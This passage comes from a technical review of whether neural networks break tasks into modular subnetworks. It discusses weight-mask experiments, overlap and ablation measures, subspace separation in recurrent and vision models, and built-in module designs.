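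Step 4 has a technical problem. A switch jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in *l* usually changes nothing, and training has no slope to follow. Csordás and colleagues therefore draw two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and compute

s = σ(*l* − log(log U₁ / log U₂))

The switch is on if *s* is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(*l*). If *l* = 2.2, draws of 0.5 and 0.2 give *s* = 0.95, so the switch is on, while draws of 0.01 and 0.9 give *s* = 0.17, so it is off. The network runs with the switch set to 0 or 1, but the training program calculates its adjustments as if the switch had the value *s*, which varies smoothly. This substitution is called a straight-through estimator.

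Each switch must either keep its weight unchanged or set it to zero. If a mask could multiply one weight by 0.3 and another by 0.8, training the mask could create a new function out of the old weights.

If the strength of the penalty, α, is too low, unneeded weights stay on in every mask and the subtasks appear to share them, while if it is too high, the mask loses weights that the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until accuracy began to drop and then lowering it slightly. To check repeatability, they trained two masks for the same pair of classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Across 100 such repetitions, the two masks overlapped by 93% on average.

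### Measuring overlap

Two measures compare the masks for subtasks A and B. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights that both masks keep, divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) is the number that both masks keep, divided by the number that the smaller mask keeps.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, A's mask keeps 100, B's keeps 300, and 60 weights are in both. Together, the masks keep 100 + 300 − 60 = 340 different weights, so the IoU is 60/340, or 0.18. The IoMin is 60/100, or 0.6. The subtasks look mostly separate by IoU, even though most of A's weights also serve B, as the IoMin shows. If B used all of A's weights and 200 more, the IoMin would be 1 but the IoU only 0.33.

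Both numbers need to be compared with chance. Two random masks of these sizes would share about 30 weights, giving an IoU of 0.08 and an IoMin of 0.3. The masks in the example share twice as many weights as chance predicts, even though their IoU of 0.18 looks low. Larger masks overlap more by chance. For example, two random masks that each keep half the weights have an IoU of about 0.33.

Network size also affects overlap. Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small for their task share more weights across subtasks, and that the amount of sharing kept changing as they enlarged networks that could already solve the task. The researchers therefore rely mainly on how accuracy changes when they remove weights.

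### Two operations, or one operation twice

Csordás and colleagues began with arithmetic on two-digit numbers, which the network received as on/off inputs rather than images. In one task, the network had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input, and the two operations shared the same units. In the other, it had to add two pairs of numbers, and each pair had its own units. All answers were modulo 100, so a guess would be right about 1% of the time.

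In the feedforward networks, each mask on its own gave 100% accuracy on its subtask and at most 1% on the other. With only the addition weights on, the network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. The table shows the results of removing the same weights from the complete network.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on that subtask | Accuracy on the other subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 69% |
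| Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Second sum | 21% | 92% |

Removing the addition weights left much of the multiplication intact, but removing the multiplication weights ruined both operations. One reason is that multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights, so removing them took out much more of the network. This difference also limits the IoU to 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if multiplication used every addition weight. The masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. In an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps, removing either operation's weights destroyed both.

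Surprisingly, the two sums separate in both directions, even though they are the same operation on the same range of numbers. Few hidden weights appeared in both masks, so the network had learned addition separately for each sum.

Part of this separation comes from the experiment's design, because the two sums use different input and output units. Their masks can't overlap in the first and last layers, and removing the first sum's weights cuts that sum off from its inputs. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the removal in the hidden layers only. In the first and last layers, they kept the weights that a mask for the whole task had selected. Removing the first sum's hidden weights reduced accuracy to 7% on the first sum and 62% on the second, so the sums are still separated in the hidden layers, but less cleanly than in the earlier 94% result.

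When they instead left all the weights in the first and last layers on, accuracy on both sums stayed at around 90%, even for the sum whose hidden weights they had removed. The network evidently contained several ways of doing the same sum, and the mask had kept just one of them. A mask therefore identifies weights that are sufficient for a subtask, but the whole network may also use other weights for it.

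If a network contained several adders that could each handle either sum, the search might select a different one for each sum and make a shared system look like two separate ones. After training, Csordás and colleagues copied the first sum's input and output weights over the second sum's, so that the hidden layers received identical signals for both. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers, so the search can evidently detect sharing and doesn't choose between equivalent sets of weights at random. But it might still select different adders when the two sums reach the hidden layers in different forms.

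### Scrambled digits and photographs

Csordás and colleagues tested reuse on images with permuted MNIST. Each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way, and the network learns 11 such tasks in a row. A new task only requires a new first layer to undo the scrambling, because the later layers can recognise digits as before. After each task, they froze the weights it had used and trained the rest on the next task. They reset the first layer every time so that a shortage of free weights there couldn't prevent reuse.

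Although tasks could in principle have shared the later layers completely, a new task took less than 20% of its weights from earlier tasks as long as the layer had free space. Sharing rose only when a layer filled up, starting with the small output layer. This procedure trains the mask and the weights together, one task after another, so it shows how networks use spare capacity rather than how they organise two subtasks learned at the same time.

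To test networks on photographs, the researchers trained convolutional networks on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, then trained a mask on nine of them. The weights that a mask for all ten classes kept but this mask discarded should be those that only the missing class needed. The researchers left the connections to that class's output in place so that the network could still choose it. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percentage points in a small network. It fell by almost 100 in ResNet-110, a much deeper network, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

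The method probably exaggerates this result, which is surprisingly clean for networks that supposedly depend on shared features. "Aeroplane" is never the right answer in the nine-class data, so mask training can reduce the error by removing weights that favour it. Some of those weights may also have helped with other classes, but not enough to offset the wrong aeroplane answers they caused. The small network also relied less on class-specific weights when Csordás and colleagues trained it without dropout.

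### Why a network might learn to add twice

Csordás and colleagues summarized their findings in a talk by saying modules "tend to resist sharing". The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped considerably in the outer layers, while the masks for the two sums overlapped little in any layer. This also fits their conclusion that the layout of inputs and outputs matters more than the function.

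Their explanation is that routing is hard to learn. To use one adder for both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, the network has to deliver *c* and *d* to the adder in the same form as *a* and *b*, and send each result to the right output. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry a number from one layer to the next also transform it, and nothing in training makes two sets of input weights produce matching patterns. In the copying experiment, the experimenters supplied the matching patterns by hand, and one set of hidden weights could then compute both sums.

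Later work offers some support for the routing explanation. In *CTL++*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2022) trained transformers to apply simple functions to symbols one after another, then tested them on combinations of functions not seen in training. Networks that succeeded represented the outputs of functions from different groups in compatible ways, while networks that failed did not. The incompatible outputs resemble the mismatch that the routing explanation describes, although the task involves no images.

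But some of the duplication may have occurred simply because nothing rewarded sharing. In a second permuted MNIST experiment, Csordás and colleagues set the masks' initial probability of including a weight to 0.88 if earlier tasks had used it and to as little as 0.27 if they hadn't. Sharing in the later layers rose considerably. The new first layers could evidently learn to feed the existing later layers when the starting conditions favoured it, so routing can't be too hard to learn, at least for scrambled digits.

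The explanation matters less for networks that reuse weights by design, as convolutional networks do. A transformer also applies the same weights to every part of its input, but Csordás and colleagues point out that this helps only when the repeated operations can run in parallel within one layer. A transformer could use one multiplier for both products in *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*, but not for the two steps of *a* × *b* × *c*, because the second multiplication uses the result of the first and so has to happen in a later layer.

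### Inside, touching and number

Lepori and colleagues applied the method to vision networks, using the odd-one-out task. Each rule combines two of the three subtasks "inside", "touching" and "number", where "number" means the image contains the right number of shapes. They trained three copies of each network on each rule, starting from different random weights, and then trained three masks per subtask on every copy.

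Lepori and colleagues tested ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and Wide ResNet50, a version with more channels. They also tried a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information across them. They required 90% accuracy, but the best of 16 combinations of transformer settings reached 86% on touching and number, 54% on inside and number, and 46% on inside and touching. They therefore left the transformer out, so the study provides no evidence about how transformers organise these subtasks.

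One ResNet50 also fell short, reaching 75.9% on the inside-and-touching task, while every other ResNet scored above 99%. Judging only one of the two properties gives about 75% accuracy, so this network had probably learned only half of the rule. If so, there was no second subtask to find in it.

They train masks slightly differently from the earlier method, using σ(β*s*) instead of drawing random switches. Here *s* is a trained number for each weight, and β grows during training. A weight with *s* = 0.05 starts about half on, at 0.51 when β is 1, and is almost fully on when β reaches 200, while a weight with *s* = −0.05 ends almost fully off.

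For each mask, they calculate accuracy on its own subtask minus accuracy on the other, once for the kept weights alone and once for the rest of the network. If the subtasks are separate, the difference should be positive for the kept weights and negative for the rest.

The first difference was positive and statistically significant for every subtask in both architectures. So each network contains a set of weights that performs better on "inside" than on "touching", another that does the reverse, and similar sets for the other rules. This result alone does little to show that the networks form separate modules.

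### Masks also work in random networks

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a powerful kind of training. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that a well-chosen mask raises an untrained network to 80% accuracy on MNIST, where guessing would get about 10%. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that earlier researchers had reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10 by learning the masks, and that its own masks were the first to match an ordinary dense network on that dataset. In *Double-Scoring* (2026), Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues masked random networks with three hidden layers of 256 neurons and reached 82.7% on Fashion-MNIST with about 81% of the weights off, while random masks did no better than guessing.

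We wouldn't say that those random networks contained a module for recognising trousers before the search began. Searching for an "inside" mask might likewise create an inside detector from weights that the trained network uses for something else or doesn't use.

Csordás and colleagues checked for this problem by masking only the early layers, or only the late ones, and leaving the rest of the network whole. If the mask had built a new function, the masked layers should no longer work with the untouched ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large double-addition network with masked early layers, where they suspect the mask cut through several parallel pathways. That explanation is consistent with the redundant adders they found in their removal experiments.

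They also argue that a mask for part of the original task is unlikely to create a new solution, because the best one is already in the network. This seems right if the network performs the subtask, but the odd-one-out experiment is supposed to test whether it does. A network that matched images against a single template for "inside and touching" would have no inside detector for the mask to select.

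Lepori and colleagues therefore trained masks on random ResNet50s, using the same settings as for the trained ones. These masks also produced subnetworks that did better on their own subtask than on the other. The first difference did not differ significantly between trained and random ResNet50s at the 5% level for any of the six combinations of rule and subtask. Results from running the kept weights alone are therefore not evidence of a module in these networks, and the case for modules depends on the removal test.

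Copying a subnetwork into a new network provides another kind of evidence. Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023), in *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, trained a transformer to compute *a* + *ab* modulo 7 and found a subnetwork for *ab*. They copied it into a network with otherwise random weights and trained that network on *a*² + *ab*. With 1,000 informative examples, accuracy was nearly perfect, compared with an average of 50.6% for networks trained from scratch. Copying randomly chosen weights helped much less. However, the experiment doesn't show that the first network used the subnetwork to compute *ab*. The mask could have assembled a multiplier from weights that the network didn't use for multiplication, and copying that would have helped just as much.

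### What removal showed

Removing the weights gave much more mixed results. The table shows whether removing a subtask's weights harmed performance on that subtask significantly more than on the other.

| Rule | Weights removed | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and touching | Inside | No | No |
| Inside and touching | Touching | No | Yes |
| Inside and number | Inside | Yes | No |
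| Inside and number | Number | Yes | No |
| Touching and number | Touching | Yes | Yes |
| Touching and number | Number | No | No |

Five of the twelve removals had the expected effect. The only double dissociation was for inside and number in ResNet50, and it didn't appear in Wide ResNet50. Each result comes from at most three networks. The standard errors that Lepori and colleagues used tend to be too small with so few networks, so some of the five may be less certain than they look.

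Touching and number gave the same one-sided result in both architectures. Removing the touching weights harmed touching more than number, but removing the number weights harmed both about equally. Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 judges touching in a small module and number more diffusely, but their weight counts don't support the word "small". In two of the three ResNet50s, the touching subnetworks kept over six million weights, roughly a third or more of those available, while the number subnetworks kept under 700,000. Removing a third of the weights in the late layers does heavy damage, and touching may just be more fragile than number. Removing the same number of random weights from the same layers would help to test this.

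The random ResNet50s are not much use as a control. Removing a subnetwork left them at chance on both test sets, and the trained networks differed from them in three of six cases, the same three that the table marks for ResNet50. An untrained network probably has little skill to lose, so comparing against it is almost the same as testing whether the difference is zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists some more demanding comparisons, such as a partly trained network or one with a single block of layers randomised. Another would be to train masks for arbitrary subtasks, such as telling apart two random halves of the images. If those subtasks separated as cleanly as "inside" and "number", the separation would be a product of the search.

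The selection of settings also favoured the trained networks. For each network and subtask, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of learning rate, starting values and first masked layer. Among those whose subnetwork reached 90% on its own subtask, they chose the combination with the largest removal effect on a validation set. They then reused these settings for the random networks. A fairer control would search for settings separately for the random networks. The published effects are best read as the cleanest separation the method could find.

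Both kinds of ResNet have four stages of layers, and a mask could cover the whole network or start at the third or fourth stage. In all five successful cases, the chosen starting point was the third or fourth stage in every copy of the network. So wherever removal separated two subtasks, the first two stages remained intact for both, as one would expect if "inside", "touching" and "number" all start from the same outlines and diverge only later.

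Lepori and colleagues measured overlap in one ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number". The three masks for "inside" were nearly identical, with IoUs above 0.95 in every layer. The three for "number" overlapped much less, with IoUs between 0.13 and 0.52, so the search found a somewhat different set of weights each time. The IoU between masks for different subtasks was only 0.03 to 0.12 in the convolutional layers and 0.24 to 0.32 in the two layers after them.

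The low overlap between subtasks, which they take as support for modularity, is about what unrelated masks would have. The masks kept about 27% of the available weights for "inside" and 15% for "number", and random masks of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.11. The published figures compare only the weights on which all three masks for a subtask agreed, which lowers the chance value to very roughly 0.05. The low overlap rules out a single set of weights for both subtasks, but it is not evidence that training pushed them apart. For this network, the removal results are better evidence than the overlap.

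Pretraining ResNet50 on the same images without labels didn't make the subtasks separate more cleanly. Lepori and colleagues also pruned the networks trained on touching and number before searching them, and the results closely resembled those from the full networks.

### How far the two studies agree

Csordás and colleagues found that networks fail to reuse modules, and Lepori and colleagues found that networks often break a task into modular parts. Both can be true, because the first finding is about reuse and the second is about specialisation. A network that used a separate set of weights for every computation would produce both results.

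The experiments that can be compared directly are those on addition and multiplication and those on the odd-one-out rules, because in each case two different functions use the same inputs and outputs. Their findings are fairly similar: masks isolate each subtask, removing one subtask while preserving the other often works in only one direction, and the subtasks are more separate further from the input. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless call the separation between addition and multiplication limited, while Lepori and colleagues call comparable results substantial evidence of modular subnetworks.

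The two groups do disagree about what a failure to generalise means. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Masks trained on some commands discarded weights that the network needed for others, although the same rules governed both. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the network had learned patterns rather than reusable rules. Lepori and colleagues reply that the earlier group didn't look for a subnetwork that performs one operation, such as repeating an action. That criticism is fair, but Lepori and colleagues didn't test whether such a subnetwork would work on new combinations.

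No one seems to have directly replicated either study's image experiments. The closest recent use of trained masks is by Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*. They studied agents that steer towards an object of a given colour in a grid world, or towards a given species in a simulated sea. An extra input specifies the target. Of the weights used by at least one task, 97% to 98% were in every task's mask and about 1.5% were in only one. More than four fifths of the task-specific weights were on connections from the extra input.

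This is what Csordás and colleagues' rule predicts, because the tasks share all their other inputs and their outputs. But the functions are also nearly identical, so we can't tell from this result whether the sharing came from the common inputs and outputs or from the similar functions. The measured sharing may also be too high. The masks removed only 13% of the weights in the grid world and 33% in the sea, which suggests that the penalty was weak, and weights that no task needed would then count as shared. In the sea, the complete network also hadn't learned the tasks well.

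*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes DiscoGP, a newer variant of the method that handles redundancy. It trains a mask so that the kept weights do the subtask and the remaining weights perform at chance. On the double-addition networks, this should force the mask to include the spare adders. The remaining weights' failure on the mask's own subtask would then be uninformative, because the mask was trained to produce it, but their accuracy on the other subtask would still be a valid test.

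The nearest equivalent for paired digits is by Shi and colleagues, who score weights instead of training a mask. They switch off one weight at a time, measure how much the output for each rule changes, and keep the quarter of the weights in each layer that matter most for a rule. In 30 networks trained on digit-pair arithmetic with a sparsity penalty, the kept weights did better on their own rule than on the other rules, though by varying amounts. The study measures performance by counting correct binary digits, so its results are hard to compare with the accuracies in the other studies. Switching off one weight at a time can also miss a computation that the network performs twice.

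## Whether subtasks occupy separate neurons or separate directions

Removing neurons can damage two subtasks equally even when the network keeps them perfectly separate in different directions. This happens when every neuron carries a mixture of the two and the next layer unmixes them.

Suppose two neurons encode whether each of two digits is odd. Let *a* be 1 if the left digit is odd and −1 if it is even, and let *b* be the same for the right digit. Neuron 1 has activity *a* + *b*, and neuron 2 has activity *a* − *b*. The next layer computes *a* as half the sum of the two activities, and *b* as half the difference when neuron 2's activity is subtracted from neuron 1's. If either result is zero, the layer's output for that digit is random.

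Switching off neuron 1 leaves (*a* − *b*)/2 as the estimate of *a* and (*b* − *a*)/2 as the estimate of *b*. Both estimates are correct when one digit is odd and the other even, and both are zero otherwise, so accuracy on each subtask falls to 75%. Switching off neuron 2 also reduces accuracy on each subtask to 75%.

We can plot the two activities as a point on a graph. Changing *a* moves the point along the diagonal where both activities rise or fall together, and changing *b* moves it along the other diagonal, where one rises as the other falls. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each subtask its own axis. To remove the left digit's axis, we subtract the average of the two activities from both. This leaves *b* and −*b*, so the next layer can recover *b* exactly but not *a*.

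| What the experimenter removes | Accuracy on the left digit | Accuracy on the right digit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
| The left digit's direction | 50% | 100% |
| The right digit's direction | 100% | 50% |

Rotating the axes does not always separate the subtasks. If neuron 1 has activity *a* + *b* and neuron 2 has activity *b*, then changing *a* affects only neuron 1, while changing *b* affects both equally. These two directions are 45 degrees apart, so rotated axes, which stay perpendicular, cannot line up with both. Axes that are not perpendicular can still separate *a* from *b*, because neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gives *a*, and neuron 2 gives *b*.

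### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues turned this into a test with three levels. At each level, they look for a matrix *Q* that converts a layer's activity *h* into new coordinates, *z* = *Qh*. They divide these coordinates into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder.

| Level | What *Q* may do | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Sort the neurons into groups | Each function has its own neurons |
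| Rotation | Turn the axes, keeping all distances and angles | Each function has its own directions, perpendicular to the other's |
| Bounded linear map | Turn, stretch and slant the axes, up to a limit | Each function has its own directions, at any angle |

The limit applies to the ratio of the map's largest stretch to its smallest. This ratio is 1 for a rotation and about 2.6 for the slanted axes in the example. Without a limit, the map could magnify information that is barely present in the network. Each level includes the one above it in the table, so the strictest level that works describes how the network arranges the two functions.

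For networks trained on explicit tasks, the researchers train *Q* together with two linear readouts. One readout must answer task A using only A's part, and the other must answer task B using only B's part. Training can't adjust a reordering in small steps, so they first let each neuron belong fractionally to several positions, then round the result to the nearest true reordering.

They judge the result by removing one part of the network's activity. At every time step, they convert the activity to the new coordinates, set that part to zero, convert back and let the network continue. The dissociation score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. If the difference is negative, the score is zero.

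### Removal in recurrent networks

The causal evidence comes from recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 cognitive tasks, with an input that specifies the current task. They mainly compare the task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with the task of reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used tanh, which allows negative activity, and others used softplus, a smooth function that is never negative.

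In a second experiment, tanh networks received noisy evidence about colour and motion together, plus a cue indicating which to report. This is closer to an attribute-combination task, although the inputs were not images but one number for colour and one for motion at every time step.

| Network and pair of tasks | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus; opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
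| Tanh; opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh; colour and motion | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

The neuron scores in the first two rows come from ranking neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. Training a reordering of the neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. A rotation therefore separated the two tasks fairly well in the tanh network, although no grouping of neurons could. This supports the strong claim that the network relies on different directions for the two tasks.

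The scores can't be compared between rows because their maximums differ. The colour-and-motion networks were right 87% of the time, and guessing gives 50%, so removing a part can lower accuracy by at most about 37 percentage points. Removing the motion part lowered accuracy to 51% on motion but only to 84% on colour. Removing the colour part lowered it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The score of 0.28 is therefore about three quarters of the maximum. In the direction tasks, a random answer is right 20% of the time, so the maximum is near 0.8 unless the damage makes the network systematically wrong. The tanh network's 0.47 is therefore a less complete separation than it seems next to 0.28. It is also the best result from all the part sizes and stretching limits the researchers tried.

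A flexible search can create the structure it is meant to find, as weight masks did in random networks. The controls suggest this did not happen in the colour-and-motion networks, where random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on average and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. Removing a selected part also has an advantage over running it alone, because the damaged network must still answer through its own output weights.

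Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) explain why softplus networks separated by neuron and tanh networks did not. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, they studied similar networks and inferred that tanh networks contain clusters "not aligned to unit axes". In their account, a network has to keep computations that might interfere in perpendicular directions. If activity must be kept low and can't be negative, the perpendicular directions that need the least activity are the neurons themselves. This agrees with the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, in which the same two constraints favour separate neurons.

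Pairs of overlapping tasks did not separate at any level. One pair compared two stimuli with and without a delay between them, and another added a cue to ignore some of the stimuli. These pairs scored at most 0.05, even with the most favourable linear map. Reuse of a single comparison module could also explain the low scores. Driscoll and colleagues found this kind of reuse in their networks, where tasks that required remembering a direction shared one memory mechanism. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also reused mechanisms across tasks, so a shortage of neurons did not cause the reuse.

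### Information that the network does not need

The colour-and-motion networks also show why removal matters, because removing the single direction that best predicted either quantity changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues used regression to find these directions, one for the strength of the motion evidence and one for colour. Each accounted for about 77% of the variation in its quantity, and the two were almost perpendicular, which is a clean separation by the usual standards of decoding.

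The networks evidently had the same information in other directions too. The linear map separated the tasks only when each part had many more dimensions, and the score levelled off at around 15 to 20 dimensions. An experimenter may therefore be able to read a property from a direction that the network doesn't depend on. So far, the evidence from vision models shows only that properties can be read from directions.

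### Content and style in vision models

For pretrained vision models, Saha and colleagues used pairs of images that share either a scene or an artistic style. They trained *Q* so that two images have similar activity in the content part if they show the same scene, and different activity otherwise. The style part is trained the same way, with pairs that share a style. They used activity from the last layer before the output, training on 800 scenes in 800 styles and testing on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles.

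The scores count matches among each test image's 99 nearest neighbours. The style ratio is the number of style matches in the style part divided by the number in the content part. The content ratio is the number of content matches in the content part divided by the number in the style part. A value of 1 means no separation. Swin is a transformer that processes the image in shifting windows, and DINO is a transformer trained without labels. ConvNeXt, VGG and ResNet are convolutional networks.

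| Model | Neurons: style, content | Rotation: style, content | Linear map: style, content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 1.1, 1.0 | 7.2, 2.6 | 16.1, 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.9, 1.7 | 7.4, 3.4 | 15.3, 10.1 |
| VGG-19 | 1.4, 1.1 | 3.5, 1.6 | 9.9, 3.7 |
| DINO ViT-Base | 1.7, 1.4 | 5.1, 2.3 | 14.0, 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3, 1.0 | 1.2, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.2 |

In most of these models, sorting neurons barely separates the two properties, while a linear map separates them well. The ResNets are the exception at every size tested. The researchers suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that a linear map can't easily extract.

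A second measure ranks the levels in the same order. In Swin-Base, activity is more strongly correlated in the style part than in the content part for images that share a style, and the reverse is true for images that share a scene. The gap is smallest for reordering, larger for rotation and largest for a linear map.

The separation is less complete than the ratios suggest. In Swin-Base, even with the linear map, the style part's nearest neighbour was an image of the same scene 69% as often as the content part's was. The leak of style into the content part was small, at 14%. Part of the linear map's improvement over the rotation may also come from the measure, because nearest neighbours depend on distances, which a rotation preserves but a linear map can stretch to suit the task. Some of the maps stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another, so they were only loosely bounded.

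Shuffling the content and style labels brought all the ratios in Swin-Base close to 1, so the method can't separate arbitrary groups of images. On handwritten digits in 100 styles, the method separated a digit's content from its style but not from its category. This was expected, because the exact content determines which digit it is, so content and category can't be independent.

The paper's abstract states that content and style "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the vision experiments include no ablation. The paper leaves as a next step removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can still recognise objects. The results support the claim that content and style can be read from different directions, but not that the models use those directions for different jobs.

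### A sparse readout of coloured digits

Li and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits seems at first to show the opposite, that single neurons specialise. They trained a network on images of coloured digits, then froze everything except the last layer of weights and retrained that layer twice, once to classify the digit and once to classify the colour. Both times they added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, the digit readout used numbers 1, 10 and 27, and the colour readout used only number 14.

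Li and colleagues' conclusion that these four neurons alone were involved in extracting the two features doesn't follow, because an L1 penalty discards neurons that merely repeat what another neuron provides. Suppose one neuron has activity *x*, another has activity 0.9*x*, and the readout must produce *x*. Using only the first neuron takes a weight of 1, and using only the second takes about 1.11. Any mixture has a total weight in between, so the penalty puts all the weight on the first neuron, although both carry the same information. A penalty on squared weights would use both, with weights of about 0.55 and 0.50.

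Such repetition is common in wide networks. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) trained a network with 512 neurons in its last hidden layer to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They then kept a random selection of those neurons and switched off the rest, without retraining. Almost any selection of about 50 neurons was enough to classify nearly all the training images correctly. A sparse readout of that layer could select a few neurons without showing that hundreds of others were just as informative.

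The comparison with the coloured digits is tentative. Doimo and colleagues found full redundancy only in layers above a critical width, and a layer of 32 neurons may be too narrow. The redundancy also required weight decay and perfect accuracy on the training images. Deleting the four selected neurons and retraining the sparse readouts would test for redundancy directly. If the new readouts do equally well with other neurons, the information they use was not confined to the first four.

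Li and colleagues do not report how accurate their readouts were or how removing the selected neurons affected the network's answers. The colour neuron could be left over from early training, when the network relied on colour, and have little influence on the final answer. The experiment does support the claim that the two properties can be read from different neurons. In the two-neuron example at the start of this section, by contrast, any accurate linear readout of either digit would need both neurons.

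### Separable activity and separate computation

Li and colleagues wanted evidence that each property has its own subnetwork, a stronger claim that their theory assumes. A readout of the last hidden layer can't test this, because separate directions in one layer don't show that separate weights produced them.

Finding separate directions for shape and colour doesn't show that the network separated them, because they already have separate directions in the pixels of the coloured images. The network could just preserve that separation. The same doubt applies to content and style, because the controls for the vision models change the labels, the functions and the sizes of the parts, but never replace the trained network with an untrained one.

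Convolutional layers are a second counterexample. The same filters respond to two side-by-side digits, yet an experimenter can remove the responses to one digit and leave the responses to the other.

Even when two stages of a task use different directions of activity, they may share a single mechanism. Driscoll and colleagues trained a recurrent network to remember a direction and later respond in that direction. During the wait, the network's activity settled on a ring of stable states, one for each remembered direction, that had no effect on the output. During the response, the activity lay on a ring that did affect the output. The researchers then gradually changed the input from its value in the first period to its value in the second, and found a ring at every step. They concluded that there was only one ring, which the input had rotated. Comparing only the two periods might have suggested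 separate modules for memory and responding.

A network can also have separate modules when a later layer has no separate directions for the subtasks. Suppose two sets of neurons with no shared weights process the left and right digits, and a later layer encodes only the sum, in a single neuron. That neuron provides only one direction, so no rotation or other linear map can separate the digits there. Testing only the later layer would miss the two separate sets of neurons.

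Removing a subspace gives stronger evidence than reading from it, because removal shows that the rest of the network depends on that subspace. But it doesn't identify the weights that produce the activity in the subspace. To find those, an experimenter has to remove weights from earlier layers, for example with a mask for each subtask. If the two subtasks have cleanly separate subspaces but removing either one's earlier weights harms both, the network computes the subtasks together and stores only their results separately.

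## Whether built-in modules take one subtask each

A designer can also build modules into the network, so that the only question is what each one does. In the what-and-where task, Jacobs and Jordan's expert modules divided the subtasks cleanly, but there were only two, and the gate received a signal identifying which one to do. Under less favourable conditions, built-in modules often share the subtasks, or one module goes unused.

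### Two modules with adjustable wiring

Béna and Goodman built networks from two modules of *n* neurons each. The modules are recurrent, so their neurons feed back into one another over two to five time steps, usually while the images stay the same. Every neuron connects to all the neurons in its own module. Only a fraction *p* of the *n*² possible connections between the modules exist in each direction. The networks do the parity-choice task, in which one bit is enough for the modules to cooperate.

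The study concentrates on three layouts.

| Layout | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pathways | Each module sees one digit | Each module has its own readout, and the one with the largest value decides |
| Fused pathways | Each module sees one digit | One readout uses both modules |
| Shared pathway | Both modules see both digits | One readout uses both modules |

With separate readouts, only the deciding module's answer counts towards the error. The other module learns from that example only through the connections between the two modules. This forces the network to train those connections, because the modules can't exchange information any other way.

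### Three measures and one score

Béna and Goodman measured the link between a module and a digit in three ways:

- **Probing.** Freeze the trained network and train a new one to name the digit from one module's activity alone.
- **Ablation.** Freeze the network and train a readout to name the digits from both modules together. Then switch one module off and see how much worse the readout does on each digit.
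- **Correlation.** Compare a module's activity on two examples that share one digit. If the module specialises in the left digit, its activity should be more alike when the left digits match.

Each measure gives a value M(m, k) for module *m* and digit *k*. The researchers rescale it so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one:

M̄(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b) / (1 − b)

Here *b* is the value to expect without a link. For probing and ablation it is 0.1, the accuracy of a guess, and for correlation it is the average over all pairs of digits. A module's specialisation is the difference between its two links, and the network's score combines the two modules:

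F₁ = M̄(1, left) − M̄(1, right), and likewise F₂ for module 2

F = |F₁ − F₂| / 2

Suppose a probe of module 1 correctly identifies the left digit 91% of the time and the right digit 28% of the time. The rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.2, so F₁ is 0.7. If the two accuracies are swapped for module 2, F₂ is −0.7 and F is 0.7.

The score can hide a good deal, as these extreme cases show.

| What a probe can read | F₁ | F₂ | F |
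|---|---|---|---|
| Left digit from module 1, right digit from module 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both digits from module 1, right digit from module 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both digits from both modules | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left digit from both modules, right digit from neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing from either module | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an earlier version of the study, Béna and Goodman acknowledge that a module gets the same score whether it reads both digits perfectly or both badly. They checked the raw values to make sure this wasn't distorting their results.

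With separate readouts, one module often became the main decision-maker and could identify both digits, while the other supplied context (second row). This is also a division of labour, as the researchers say, but their measures don't detect it.

### Why the probe needs a bottleneck

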